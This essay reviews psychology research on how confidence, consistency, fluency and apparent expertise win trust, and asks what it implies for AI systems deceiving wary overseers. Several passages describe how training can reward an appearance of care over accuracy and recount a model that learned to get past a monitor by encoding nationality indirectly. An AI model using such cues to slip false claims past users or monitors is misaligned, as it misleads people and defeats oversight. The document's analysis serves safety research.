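# Imitating general signs of trustworthiness to get past vigilance without modelling individuals

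## What vigilance is and why it might require knowing the target

Epistemic vigilance is the set of mental checks people use to avoid accepting false information from others. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) sets out the account that later work builds on. People depend heavily on what others tell them, and the interests of speaker and listener rarely match exactly. A speaker who wants some effect on a listener does best to say whatever produces it, true or false. If listeners had no defence against this, listening could easily do them more harm than good. Since people still listen to each other, Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners can adjust their trust well enough to benefit on average.

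Anyone who wants to mislead a vigilant person (the target) has to get past these checks. On one view, this requires knowing what that particular target already believes and suspects. On another, the checks rely largely on trust cues, such as a confident tone or fluent prose. Trust cues are observable features of a speaker or message that hearers take as signs of reliability, and on this view a deceiver can show them to everyone without knowing anything about any individual.

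### Checks on the source and checks on the content

Sperber and colleagues divide vigilance into two parts. One is checking the source, in which the hearer considers whether the speaker is competent, meaning that she has real information, and benevolent, meaning that she intends to share it. Their example is Joan, whom you can generally trust on Japanese prints, though less so when she is selling one. Fitting trust to the topic and the occasion takes effort, and people often rely instead on a general impression of the person, which takes less. In an experiment that Sperber and colleagues cite, Willis and Todorov showed participants photographs of faces, either for a tenth of a second or for as long as they liked, and asked how trustworthy each person was. The ratings from the two conditions correlated at 0.73, a little higher than for attractiveness (0.69). So people can form an impression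 of trustworthiness from a very brief look at a face, though the correlation doesn't show whether the impression is accurate.

In a content check, the hearer compares the claim with what she already believes. Suppose you think that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you that he is only 22. Becoming a doctor takes many years of study, so you either doubt Lucy or stop believing that Gil is a doctor. Nobody can compare a new claim with everything they know. Sperber and colleagues propose that the hearer uses only the background beliefs she already had to bring to mind to understand the sentence. This takes little effort, but the check can miss a false claim that contradicts something the hearer knows and isn't thinking about.

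Researchers disagree about how constantly people run these checks. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues held that people accept what they hear by default and examine it only afterwards. They gave participants statements about the meaning of Hopi words ("A Monishna is a star"), followed each with a signal that it was true or false, and distracted participants during some of the signals. As they predicted, distraction led people to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that nothing follows from learning that a Monishna is not a star, so participants had no reason to spend effort on it. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran a similar experiment with statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. This supports the view that people are vigilant about claims they care about, but it means accepting that their vigilance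 drops when the answer seems to matter little.

### Why a deceiver might have to track the target

A liar can use the same polished manner on everybody to get past source checks, but content checks test her claim against the hearer's beliefs, which differ from person to person. A stranger will accept that Gil is a doctor, but someone who knows that he is 22 probably won't. According to this argument, a deceiver who faces a wary target therefore has to know what that target knows, and choose the falsehood or its supporting story to fit.

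Sperber and colleagues describe a case that shows the mechanism, although their speaker is honest. Andy remarks that Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend these days. Barbara thinks he does, but expects Andy to disagree if she simply says so. Instead she says that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. Andy may have noticed the visits himself, and if not, he will probably take her word for them. Once he combines them with what he knows about why a bachelor might travel, he will find it much easier to believe that Steve has a girlfriend. Barbara has used Andy's own coherence check to persuade him, which required some idea of what he doubted and what he would accept. A liar could do the same with invented visits, but she would also need to know that Andy had not seen Steve in Boston on the weekends in question.

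Barbara draws on theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and desires to others and to reason with those attributions. Psychologists often treat it as necessary for any deception. *The Role of Cognition in Dishonest Behavior*, a review of research on lying and cheating, argues that before being dishonest, a person has to know or infer what the other already knows. Top, Verbrugge and de Weerd (2026), in *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations*, hold that successful lies require theory of mind, and cite experiments in which the children who lied better also did better on story tasks that call for it. *AI Deception* (2025) makes the same assumption about machines, listing theory of mind among the capabilities that a model needs before it can deceive.

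The evidence for this is weaker than the confident wording suggests. The most directly relevant study, *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function* (Zhao, Shang and colleagues, 2021), tested 97 Chinese children three times, about four months apart, starting at an average age of just under four. Children's understanding of who has access to which knowledge predicted how their lying developed, but their understanding of false belief, the classic test of theory of mind, did not. The tracking argument roughly predicts this, since the liar's problem is what the listener is in a position to know. But a correlation among children who all have some understanding of other minds cannot show that a deceiver with none would fail. Top and colleagues themselves also report that people detect lies badly, and that most lies come to light later, through a confession or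 new evidence. If so, a liar can often get through the conversation undetected without knowing much about the listener. The exception they mention is semantic leakage, where a liar lets slip something that an honest speaker could not have known.

The dispute matters for AI because it affects how much safety we gain by building systems that do not model people. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant urge more work on such systems, partly because manipulating people is much easier with a good psychological model of them. If deceiving a wary overseer requires modelling that overseer, a system without such a model lacks something it needs to deceive, but if general signs of trustworthiness are enough, leaving the model out protects much less.

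### The counter-argument in four premises

Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, gives a clear recent statement of the other view. Readers have a fast reflex, which Kubsch takes to be common to all of them, that treats a fluent and confident surface as a sign of competence. Developers train AI models towards what readers prefer, and the training supplies exactly that surface, whether or not the content is right. Kubsch offers this as a reply to Hugo Mercier, who argues that people are hard to deceive. Spelled out, the counter-argument needs four premises:

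1. Vigilance acts on cues that the hearer can observe.
2. People read those cues much alike.
3. An unreliable source can produce the cues cheaply.
4. Feedback pooled over many people is enough to learn which cues work.

If all four hold, an optimizer doesn't need to know anything about individuals to get claims past wary people. An optimizer is any process, such as training, selection or evolution, that changes its output towards whatever scores better. It could settle on a generic display, which shows everyone the same trust cues regardless of what each person knows or suspects.

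Premise 1 looks the most open to objection, because a content check runs on the hearer's own beliefs, which the speaker's cues can't reach. Kubsch's account offers a way around this. Careful scrutiny takes effort, so readers engage in it only when a claim seems doubtful enough to cross some threshold. A confident presentation raises trust, and can keep the claim below that threshold even when the reader has noticed that something does not fit. On this account, the presentation only has to keep the reader from following up on what the content check found, not satisfy the check itself. Kubsch acknowledges that no existing instrument measures whether readers act on such a doubt when a confident presentation encourages trust.

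The same account raises a difficulty for premise 2. Kubsch adds to the reflex a learned standard for what counts as a mark of good science, and this standard varies between readers. A reader who equates science with terminology will trust jargon. A more experienced reader may see hedging as a sign of care and distrust uniform confidence, so a display that persuades the first reader may put off the second.

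How much this weakens the counter-argument depends on what the deceiver needs. A swindler with a single rich victim has to deceive that person, so an average success rate is of little use to him. A process that is scored on its results with thousands of people can still do well if it fails to convince the sceptics, provided that it convinces more of the others.

### Individual models, population models and habits

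A deceiver who has no model of the individual target may still have a model of people in general. An individual model represents one target's knowledge, beliefs or suspicions, as Barbara's idea of Andy does. A population model represents how people generally respond, without information about any one of them. One of Kumar and Garrabrant's examples, a program that predicts whether people would approve of a described outcome, is a population model. A deceiver may also have neither kind of model and rely on a learned habit that happens to work.

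Animal behaviour gives clear examples of deception by habit. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, adapt Mitchell and Thompson's 1986 scale of deception. The stick insect is at the bottom, because its body misleads predators without the insect doing anything. Conditioned deception is above it, as when a dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens doors. In tactical deception, at the top, the deceiver acts because of the effect on another's mind, as a poker player does when bluffing. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, that points to habit, since a dog with a model of its individual owner would try something else.

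Unlike a habit, which only produces the message, a population model also lets one predict how people would take a message that nobody has sent yet.

It is easy to read too much into an AI system's output. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a program that uses one coin toss to determine whether it will trade on insider information and another to determine whether it will admit this. A quarter of the time, it outputs that it will trade and will not admit it. This looks like deceit, but the program doesn't select concealment for its effect on anyone. Trained systems can be harder to interpret. Smith and colleagues discuss a model from Farquhar and colleagues that was trained by reinforcement learning to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. The training data rewarded favouring certain nationalities, while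 a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, which got past the monitor and still carried the signal. Smith and colleagues guess that this was a reflex because the training was so narrow, but they think it would take further investigation to tell.

AI systems may still model individuals. In experiments on two families of open-weight models, Shkolnikov found direct evidence that what the recipient knows can change a model's preference for a misleading answer. The counter-argument is only that a system could mislead wary people without this sensitivity.

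### How pooled feedback trains a language model

One example of the fourth premise is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains an AI model towards outputs that human raters prefer. Asking a person to judge every output would cost too much, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to stand in for the raters. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, they show people two outputs at a time and ask which is better, because people are inconsistent when they score outputs one at a time. The reward model learns from these comparisons to predict which output people would prefer.

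Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the usual mathematics. The reward model assigns a number $r(x, y)$ to an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The chance that a rater prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

With equal scores, the chance is one half. A one-point lead raises it to about 73 per cent, and a two-point lead to about 88 per cent. Developers fit $r$ to make the raters' choices as likely as possible. They then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model, because without the penalty it may exploit mistakes in the reward model instead of giving better answers.

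In one comparison that Liu and colleagues reproduce, two models were asked who the president of South Africa is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa "as of my last update", and added that political positions change and that it is always good to check the latest sources. The rater preferred the second answer, which was more accurate and also looked more careful. The data contain the rater's choice but not the reason for it. If raters often reward the look of care, the reward model will learn to reward it too, including in answers that are wrong.

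Raters also differ from one another, and Liu and colleagues stress that raters' feedback is noisy and subjective. But the score depends only on the prompt and the answer, not on who the rater was, what she knew about the subject or how suspicious she felt. In this setup, facts about an individual can enter only through the prompt. For example, a user may mention that she is a nurse, and a model may learn to answer nurses differently.

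## Confidence and consistency as signs of reliability

Anyone can sound sure, so confidence is one of the easiest cues for a deceiver to copy. Whether copying it helps the deceiver depends on how hearers respond, which psychologists have studied mostly with invented advisers and witnesses whose confidence they can set.

### How a confident adviser wins trust

People tend to assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, called this the confidence heuristic. They showed college students forecasts from two fictional financial advisers, who each gave the chance that various stocks would rise. The moderate adviser was fairly well calibrated, meaning that his stated confidence roughly matched how often he was right. The extreme adviser predicted the same direction for every stock but with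 15 points more confidence, so that a 65 per cent chance became 80. Both were right about the direction in 18 of 24 forecasts. Students still tended to prefer the extreme adviser in all three experiments. They thought he knew more, and in the third experiment his confidence also influenced how many of his forecasts they believed had been correct.

The students' preference for the extreme adviser is understandable. Suppose the moderate adviser says 75 per cent every time, the extreme one says 90, and both are right in 18 forecasts out of 24. In those 18, the extreme adviser misses by 10 points and the moderate one by 25. In the other six, the extreme adviser misses by 90 points and the moderate one by 75. Forecasters are usually scored by the average of their squared misses, where lower is better, and this comes to 0.21 for the extreme adviser and 0.19 for the moderate one. The moderate adviser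 is therefore the better forecaster, even though the extreme one is closer to the outcome three times out of four. Students who compared them forecast by forecast could easily have thought the extreme adviser was better.

In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) ran a cleaner test, varying confidence and accuracy separately and rewarding participants for being right. In their first study, 184 people, almost all students, estimated people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. An adviser, said to have seen a full-body picture, then gave a ten-pound range and a level of confidence, and participants could revise their estimates.

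The adviser was really a script with four versions. The confident versions averaged 95 per cent confidence and the unconfident ones 30 per cent. For the first five photographs, the accurate versions always named the right band, while the inaccurate ones missed by two to four bands. Sah and colleagues measured the adviser's influence by how far people moved:

$$\text{persuasiveness} = \frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}|}$$

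A score of 0 means that the participant ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it.

Participants in this study learned the true weight after each of the first five photographs. They rated the confident but inaccurate adviser less credible on average (2.23) than the equally inaccurate adviser who was unconfident (2.84). They gave accurate advisers 4.00 if they were confident and 3.67 if they were not. Participants also moved further towards the advice of accurate advisers than that of inaccurate ones (0.84 against 0.54), and confidence made no reliable difference to how far they moved.

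In a second study with 377 people, Sah and colleagues varied whether participants could find out how accurate the adviser had been. Some learned it for free, some never learned it, and some could buy the information for one lottery ticket per photograph.

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Persuasiveness of confident advisers | Persuasiveness of unconfident advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 (no reliable difference) |
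| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Available for a lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |

Without feedback, people moved almost all the way to the confident adviser's figure, whether or not it was right. They rated the confident, accurate adviser 3.54 for credibility, while people who had seen him prove accurate rated him 4.41. Yet the two groups followed his advice to about the same extent (0.89 and 0.84). People can apparently follow a source that they say they only partly trust.

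Confident advice also made people check less. When participants had to pay for feedback, they bought it an average of 1.58 times out of five if the adviser was unconfident and 0.63 times if he was confident. Those who bought none moved 0.83 of the way towards a confident adviser and 0.42 of the way towards an unconfident one. Among buyers, confidence made no difference. Sah and colleagues warn that the buyers selected themselves, so this last comparison may partly reflect who chooses to buy feedback. Self-selection doesn't affect the drop in checking, because participants were randomly assigned to advisers.

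This fits Kubsch's suggestion that presenting a claim confidently can keep it from triggering scrutiny. But the task favoured the adviser, because participants were guessing a stranger's weight from a picture of the head and believed that the adviser had better information. They had little knowledge of their own to check his advice against, so the study is better evidence about source checks than about content checks.

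The study shows that a source needs to know little about its audience to be persuasive. The script had no information about any participant and gave the same advice to everyone who got the same version. When participants could not check the advice, the inaccurate version with high confidence did about as well as the accurate one.

### What happens when an error comes to light

Confidence makes a speaker less credible when the hearer catches a mistake. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) tested this with courtroom witnesses in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. Jarrett (2007) describes their two experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In one, 48 students read a transcript about a campus theft, in which the key witness was either absolutely sure or openly uncertain. In half of the transcripts, the witness said the thief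 left the room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said. Students who saw no error found the confident witness more credible, and those who saw the error found him less credible than the uncertain one.

In the other experiment, 103 people compared two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. They favoured the confident witness until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, then favoured the uncertain one. Although the mistake was unrelated to the accident, participants used it to judge how much a witness's certainty was worth.

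Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) propose that people presume a speaker is well calibrated until they have evidence about that speaker. The confidence heuristic, by contrast, is a shortcut that people might take even when they have such evidence. Both accounts predict that hearers who know nothing about the sources' records will trust a confident source over a less confident one. The behaviour of Sah's participants fits both accounts when they had no feedback, and favours the presumption of calibration when feedback was free.

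In *Speaker trustworthiness*, Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023) repeated the 2008 design online and found that hearers also care about the grounds for a speaker's confidence. Their 108 participants read two conflicting accounts of a car accident. Both witnesses picked out the same man as a passenger, but only one of them was sure. At first, 63 per cent believed the confident witness. When participants learned that both witnesses had picked the wrong man, the figure fell to 22 per cent. It returned to 63 per cent when they learned that the passenger had an identical twin who was a friend of the driver, which made the mistake understandable.

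In a companion experiment with 109 people, both witnesses had picked the right man, and 74 per cent of participants believed the confident one. Participants then read that camera footage showed the passenger had his back turned the whole time, so neither witness could have seen his face. Belief in the confident witness fell to 49 per cent, because he had been so sure of an identification he could only have got right by luck.

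Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, explain the penalty by treating confidence as a kind of promise, so that hearers punish the broken promise as well as the error. A speaker who says she is certain accepts that she will lose standing if she is wrong, which gives hearers a reason to believe her. In the experiments, two senders gave the same advice, one of them confidently, and participants were more likely to follow the confident one. When the advice proved bad, participants came to trust the other sender more. A sender who was wrong lost less trust when participants had followed her for her competence rather than her confidence.

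None of this protects a hearer who never finds out, or who finds out after acting on the advice. A speaker can also look confident without promising much. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, had 444 people choose a partner for a task that involved reading emotions from faces. Some read that one candidate said he had done excellently in the practice round and another said he had probably scored below average. Others watched videos in which neither candidate mentioned the practice round, but one sat back with his arms spread and spoke in a confident voice, while the other hunched forward, looked down and spoke softly.

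At first, 68 per cent of the readers and 69 per cent of the viewers chose the confident candidate. Then they all learned that both candidates had scored below average. Support for the confident candidate fell to 40 per cent among the readers but barely changed, at 67 per cent, among the viewers. A repeat with an age-guessing task gave much the same result.

Tenney and colleagues attribute the difference to plausible deniability. A statement about one's score can turn out to be false, but posture is not clearly about anything in particular. When they tied the confident manner to a specific claim in a later experiment, it harmed the candidate as much as words did. The man in the video may not have been overconfident, since he was only talking about matters such as where he came from. Still, a generally confident manner is useful to a deceiver because it wins trust without giving the hearer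 a particular claim to hold against him. Confident prose that never states a level of confidence might work the same way, though a reader can go back and check each sentence.

### Why consistency is a weak guide to honesty

Consistency should be harder to fake than confidence. An honest person only has to remember what happened, while a liar has to keep an invented story straight, which is why Montaigne thought liars need good memories. Legal professionals and lay people largely agree that consistent accounts suggest truth and contradictions suggest lying.

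Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall argued that liars can be more consistent than honest people. According to their repeat-versus-reconstruct hypothesis, liars settle on a story and try to repeat it because they expect people to look for contradictions. Honest people have less reason to prepare, so they reconstruct the event from memory each time. Some details drop out and new ones appear because people don't remember exactly the same things on every retelling.

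Granhag, Strömwall and Jonsson tested whether consistency is a sign of honesty by interrogating ten honest pairs and ten lying pairs twice about an alibi, which the lying pairs had made up. Lying partners agreed with each other more than honest partners did. Individually, liars and truth-tellers were equally consistent from one interrogation to the next, but truth-tellers added more new details. These results conflict with what professional lie-catchers believe, though the sample was small.

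People judging whether someone is lying still rely on consistency. Strömwall, Granhag and Jonsson asked 120 students to decide who was lying in repeated interrogations of pairs of suspects. The students' accuracy was modest, and those who had more statements to compare did no better. The reason they gave most often was consistency within a pair, but none of the cues helped much in telling liars from truth-tellers. If these suspects behaved like those in the alibi study, agreement between partners was, if anything, a reason for suspicion.

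Several studies found liars about as consistent as truth-tellers even with long gaps between interviews, which might be expected to expose liars because people forget imagined details faster than things they have seen. Granhag, Mac Giolla and colleagues make the same general point about liars' consistency in *Discriminating Between Statements of True and False Intent*.

A liar can be consistent in this way without any idea of what the hearer thinks. She only has to keep track of what she has said, and a program that works from a transcript of the conversation has its earlier statements in its input. But her lie will still fail a content check if the hearer happened to see Steve in Boston.

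### How alike people respond to these cues

The counter-argument's second premise is that people read trust cues in much the same way. The experiments on confidence support a weaker version of this. Before anyone learned of an error, people usually favoured the confident source by about two to one, which leaves a third of the audience unconvinced.

Some differences in how hearers respond to confidence are linked to things one could learn about them. Price and Stone found signs that students who enjoy effortful thinking, and those who scored higher on right-wing authoritarianism, leaned more towards the extreme adviser. If that holds up, enjoying hard thinking doesn't protect people against this cue. Psychiatric News reported an experiment in which mock jurors found moderately confident expert witnesses more credible than highly confident ones, whereas in another study lawyers and judges preferred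 high confidence. So the best level of confidence to display may depend on the audience.

In the four experiments of *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, five- and six-year-olds and adults all used a source's confidence and accuracy to judge credibility, but only the adults considered how well the two matched. Children seem to respond to confidence before they learn to correct for it by checking it against accuracy.

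The strongest support for the premise comes from research on lie detection. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2008) pooled 247 samples of people judging whether strangers were lying. After they corrected for measurement error, judges differed in skill by a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. The people being judged differed far more in how believable they were, whether they were lying or telling the truth. The liar's credibility affected the judgment more than any other difference between individuals.

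Large differences in how believable senders seem on average would be hard to explain if every judge had their own idea of what honesty looks like. Judges would disagree about who seemed trustworthy, and most senders would end up with middling averages. Judges do differ in how readily they believe people, but that mostly raises or lowers their trust in everyone.

Timothy Levine and colleagues (2011) showed how misleading an honest manner can be. They chose recordings so that in one condition the honest people looked honest and the liars looked dishonest, and in another the reverse was true. Viewers judged honesty well in the first condition but did worse than chance in the second. The people who seemed believable tended to come across as confident, composed and friendly.

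Both sets of results concern brief judgments of strangers, usually with nothing at stake for the judge, and people who know the speaker or the subject have more evidence to use. Within those limits, the results favour the second premise. Some people have a manner that strangers generally believe, and they do not need to study each listener for it to work. A company could end up with a very believable sales force just by keeping the people who sell the most, even if nobody there could say what made them believable.

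### How well confidence tracks accuracy in AI models

An AI model's confidence would be a useful cue if it were higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, found the reverse in four small open-weight models with four to eight billion parameters. The models reported moderate confidence in their answers about real facts, including unlikely ones such as the cube shape of wombat droppings. They reported less confidence about things they could not know, such as what was in the next room, and the most about plausible things that Mason and Anand had made up, such as a syndrome with an invented name.

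They summarise this with the AUC, the area under the ROC curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer came with more confidence than a randomly chosen fabricated one, counting a tie as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence does not help distinguish correct answers from fabricated ones, and 1 means that it distinguishes them perfectly. The four models scored between 0.28 and 0.36.

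A score that low means the less confident answers tend to be the more accurate ones, so a user who knew this could do better than chance by trusting them. Users who assume that confidence is calibrated will trust the more confident answers instead.

These findings may not apply to the larger systems that most people use. Mason and Anand also measured confidence by asking the models how confident they were, and the replies may not match how confident an answer sounds when nobody asks.

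They also looked for better signals, using 200 questions, half answerable and half designed to provoke fabrication. Hedging phrases were a weak guide. Answer length did somewhat better (AUC 0.63), since fabrications tended to be longer, but no combination of text features exceeded 0.70. The best single signal was entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probabilities over the possible next words, with an AUC of 0.757. Entropy also separated answerable from unanswerable questions in five other models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, with AUCs from 0.65 to 0.88. So a model's internal probabilities contain some information about whether it can answer a question that a person reading the text cannot see.

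Entropy can also be misleading. The models produced invented references with low entropy, because "Smith et al., 2024" is easy to generate, while real references came with more uncertainty. Mason and Anand also prove that a supervisor who sees only the text, and lacks the resources to verify a plausible claim, has the same evidence whether the model knew the answer or made it up. Limited checking still helped in their experiments. With no checking, the models' answers were right 75.8 per cent of the time. Checking 30 per cent of the answers, chosen by length alone, and replacing any fabrications found with an admission of ignorance raised this to 87.6 per cent. Choosing the answers by entropy raised it to 90.2 per cent.

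How much misplaced confidence misleads a user depends on whether she can check the answer. Sah's participants got written advice from a stranger with no face or voice, so the advisers are a reasonable stand-in for a chatbot, though people may not treat a machine quite as they treat a human adviser. Participants followed confident advice furthest when they could not check it, while accuracy mattered more than confidence when feedback was free. A user who asks for code and runs it gets nearly free feedback, but one who asks about an unfamiliar syndrome has to spend time checking, if she can check at all. Invented syndromes were among the topics on which the four models reported the most confidence.

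## Fluency and apparent expertise as signs of knowledge

An answer about an invented syndrome can be as easy to read as one about a real syndrome, and it can use the same medical vocabulary. Both features affect how much people trust it. Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in a message, and people tend to believe what they take in easily. Apparent expertise is how much specialist knowledge a source seems to have, which can depend on jargon, equations or an academic title. Jargon can reduce fluency while increasing apparent expertise.

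### How ease of reading affects belief

Many things that make a message easy to process have no bearing on whether it is true. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists the contrast between text and background, legible handwriting and print, clear recordings and familiar accents.

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 students 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements appeared on a white screen in colours that stood out, such as red, and others in fainter colours, such as yellow. The students judged the faint statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the clear ones true more often.

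The effect was small, with the two averages differing by about 0.13 standard deviations ($d$ ≈ 0.13). If scores follow a bell curve, a clear statement picked at random would score higher than a faint one about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if colour made no difference. Other experiments on legibility produced effects from 0.12 to well over 1, so it is hard to give a typical size. But Reber and Schwarz got their effect without knowing what any particular student believed about Osorno.

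### How repetition affects belief

Repetition also makes a statement easier to process, and psychologists have studied repetition far more than colour. In a typical experiment, participants read a list of statements and later judge the truth of a mixture of old and new ones. They tend to rate the old statements as truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies tended to report larger effects than large ones, which often happens when researchers publish their successes but not their failures. After correcting for this, they estimated the effect at 0.37, measured by $g$, a version of $d$ adjusted for small samples. On the same reading as before, a repeated statement would score higher than a new one about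 60 per cent of the time. They found no reliable difference in the effect between true and false statements, or between repeating the exact words and repeating only the meaning.

Fluency may not fully explain why repeated statements seem truer. According to referential theory, repetition also strengthens the links in memory between the ideas in a statement, so the statement fits better with the rest of what is stored there. If so, repetition partly changes the beliefs that a content check relies on.

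The effect varies little between groups of people. Ye and colleagues cite studies that found it in participants aged five to eighty and across levels of cognitive ability, even when researchers paid them to be accurate. This is stronger support than the experiments on confidence provide for the premise that people read trust cues alike. Individuals may still differ within groups that have similar averages, but a speaker would gain little from knowing which of these groups her listener belonged to.

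What people do when they first meet a statement matters more. The effect was 0.47 when participants had only read or heard the statements, 0.42 when they had done an unrelated task with them, and 0.10 when they had judged whether each one was true. A general warning that some statements might be false made no reliable difference. Evidence that a particular statement was false reversed the effect on average, so that participants rated the repeated falsehoods as less true than new statements. General suspicion therefore seems to protect people less than evaluating the particular claim, which a confident presentation discourages.

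*Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) reports four preregistered experiments on whether repeating a statement makes its source more credible as well as the statement itself, and its title indicates that it does. A feature of the message can thus affect how people judge the speaker's trustworthiness.

### Whether knowing better helps

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repeating statements made participants judge them as truer, whether or not they already knew about the subject. Researchers had long assumed that repetition works only on claims people know little about, so that nobody would come to believe that the Atlantic is the largest ocean on Earth just by hearing it again.

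Fazio and colleagues compared two accounts of how people reach these judgments. In one, a person relies on fluency if the statement feels easy, and searches her memory only if it doesn't. In the other, she searches her memory first, and fluency matters only if she finds nothing. Let $K$ be the chance that she retrieves what she knows, $F$ the chance that fluency leads her to answer "true", and $G$ the chance that she guesses "true" when she has nothing else to go on. The chance that she accepts a false statement is then

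$$P_{\text{fluency first}} = F + (1-F)(1-K)G, \qquad P_{\text{knowledge first}} = (1-K)\big[F + (1-F)G\big]$$

Suppose a reader judging a false statement has a 90 per cent chance of retrieving the relevant fact when she searches her memory, and guesses "true" half the time when she has neither knowledge nor fluency to go on. Repetition raises $F$, the probability that she relies on fluency when she considers it, from 0.1 to 0.3. Her chance of accepting the falsehood then rises from 14.5 to 33.5 per cent if she considers fluency before searching her memory, but only from 5.5 to 6.5 per cent if she considers it after failing to retrieve the fact. Fazio and colleagues found that the fluency-first account fitted their data better.

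*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) challenges that conclusion. The original knowledge-first model could not distinguish "true" answers based on fluency from those based on guessing. After the researchers fixed this and allowed for knowledge being harder to retrieve for false statements than for true ones, the two accounts did about equally well on seven existing data sets.

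To test the models more sharply, the researchers then added falsehoods so implausible that nearly anyone would reject them. Among 198 participants, repetition had an effect of 0.37 on true statements, 0.25 on plausible falsehoods and 0.17 on implausible ones. The knowledge-first model fitted these results well, and the fluency-first model fitted them poorly. In a second experiment, 126 students saw a hint before each statement. For example, a useful hint for the claim that a helicopter is an airplane without an engine was that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not. The knowledge-first model again fitted better, though far from perfectly, and useful hints did not reduce the repetition effect.

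So knowing that a claim is false seems to weaken the effect of fluency without always removing it. A deceiver who relies on fluency will do best with claims on which her hearers have no firm view, and she can choose these without knowing exactly what each hearer believes. She gains very little by repeating a claim that a hearer readily remembers is false.

### Learning that easy means false

Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011) argue that people cannot observe truth directly, so they use fluency as a cue to it, having learned that the two tend to go together. Fluency and truth could well go together because people mostly tell each other what they think is true, and a fact has one true version but many false ones, so any particular falsehood should come up less often. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* offers a formal model in which believing a repeated statement more makes a person's beliefs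 more accurate, provided that the source usually tells the truth but sometimes makes mistakes.

If people learn to associate ease of reading with truth, they should be able to learn the opposite. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach (2007) had participants classify easy statements, such as "Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher", as true or false, and gave them feedback on each answer. The true statements were always in faint colours and the false ones in clear colours. Participants then judged, without feedback, statements too obscure for them to know the answer, and tended to believe the faint ones. In a further experiment, participants who had learned from colour that easy meant false applied this to repetition, and became more likely to believe new statements than repeated ones.

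The effect of repetition has proved harder to reverse than that of colour. Other researchers trained 45 students, one group on colour and another on repetition. The colour group learned the reversed rule, but the repetition group still favoured repeated statements once the feedback stopped, even though every repeated statement in their training had been false. In a second experiment, 53 students trained on colour and then judged statements that varied in both colour and repetition. They reversed the rule only for colour. The samples were small, but the results suggest that people can learn to distrust one kind of ease while still trusting another.

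Unkelbach and Stahl, in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, conclude that repetition automatically makes a statement easier to process, but that people can change what they take that ease to mean. So readers could in principle learn that well-written text is no more likely to be true than badly written text. But the students in the later experiments learned from 60 statements with immediate feedback, and the colour of each statement perfectly indicated whether it was true. Someone who reads a chatbot's answers rarely finds out so quickly or consistently which ones were wrong.

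### Looking like an expert

In 1973 Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor to lecture to psychiatrists, psychologists and other professionals. They introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour, and coached him to fill the lecture with double talk, invented words and contradictions, delivered with warmth and humour. The 55 people who saw him, live or on film, gave mostly favourable ratings. The study had no ordinary lecture for comparison, so it can't show how much the title, the jokes and the jargon each contributed.

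Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad repeated the study in 2014 with the original film. Students again rated the lecture highly, but they did not think they had learned anything from it. The result is still evidence that people enjoy a lively lecturer with an impressive title, but it is weaker evidence that they believe him.

In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested the effect of jargon on its own by giving people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, some with added neuroscience that did nothing to explain the finding. Non-experts found the bad explanations more satisfying with the neuroscience than without it, but experts did not. Weisberg's group and others have since reproduced the effect in lay readers. Robert Michael and colleagues tested a related finding, that a picture of a brain makes an article more convincing, and found little or no effect in ten replications with nearly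 2,000 people.

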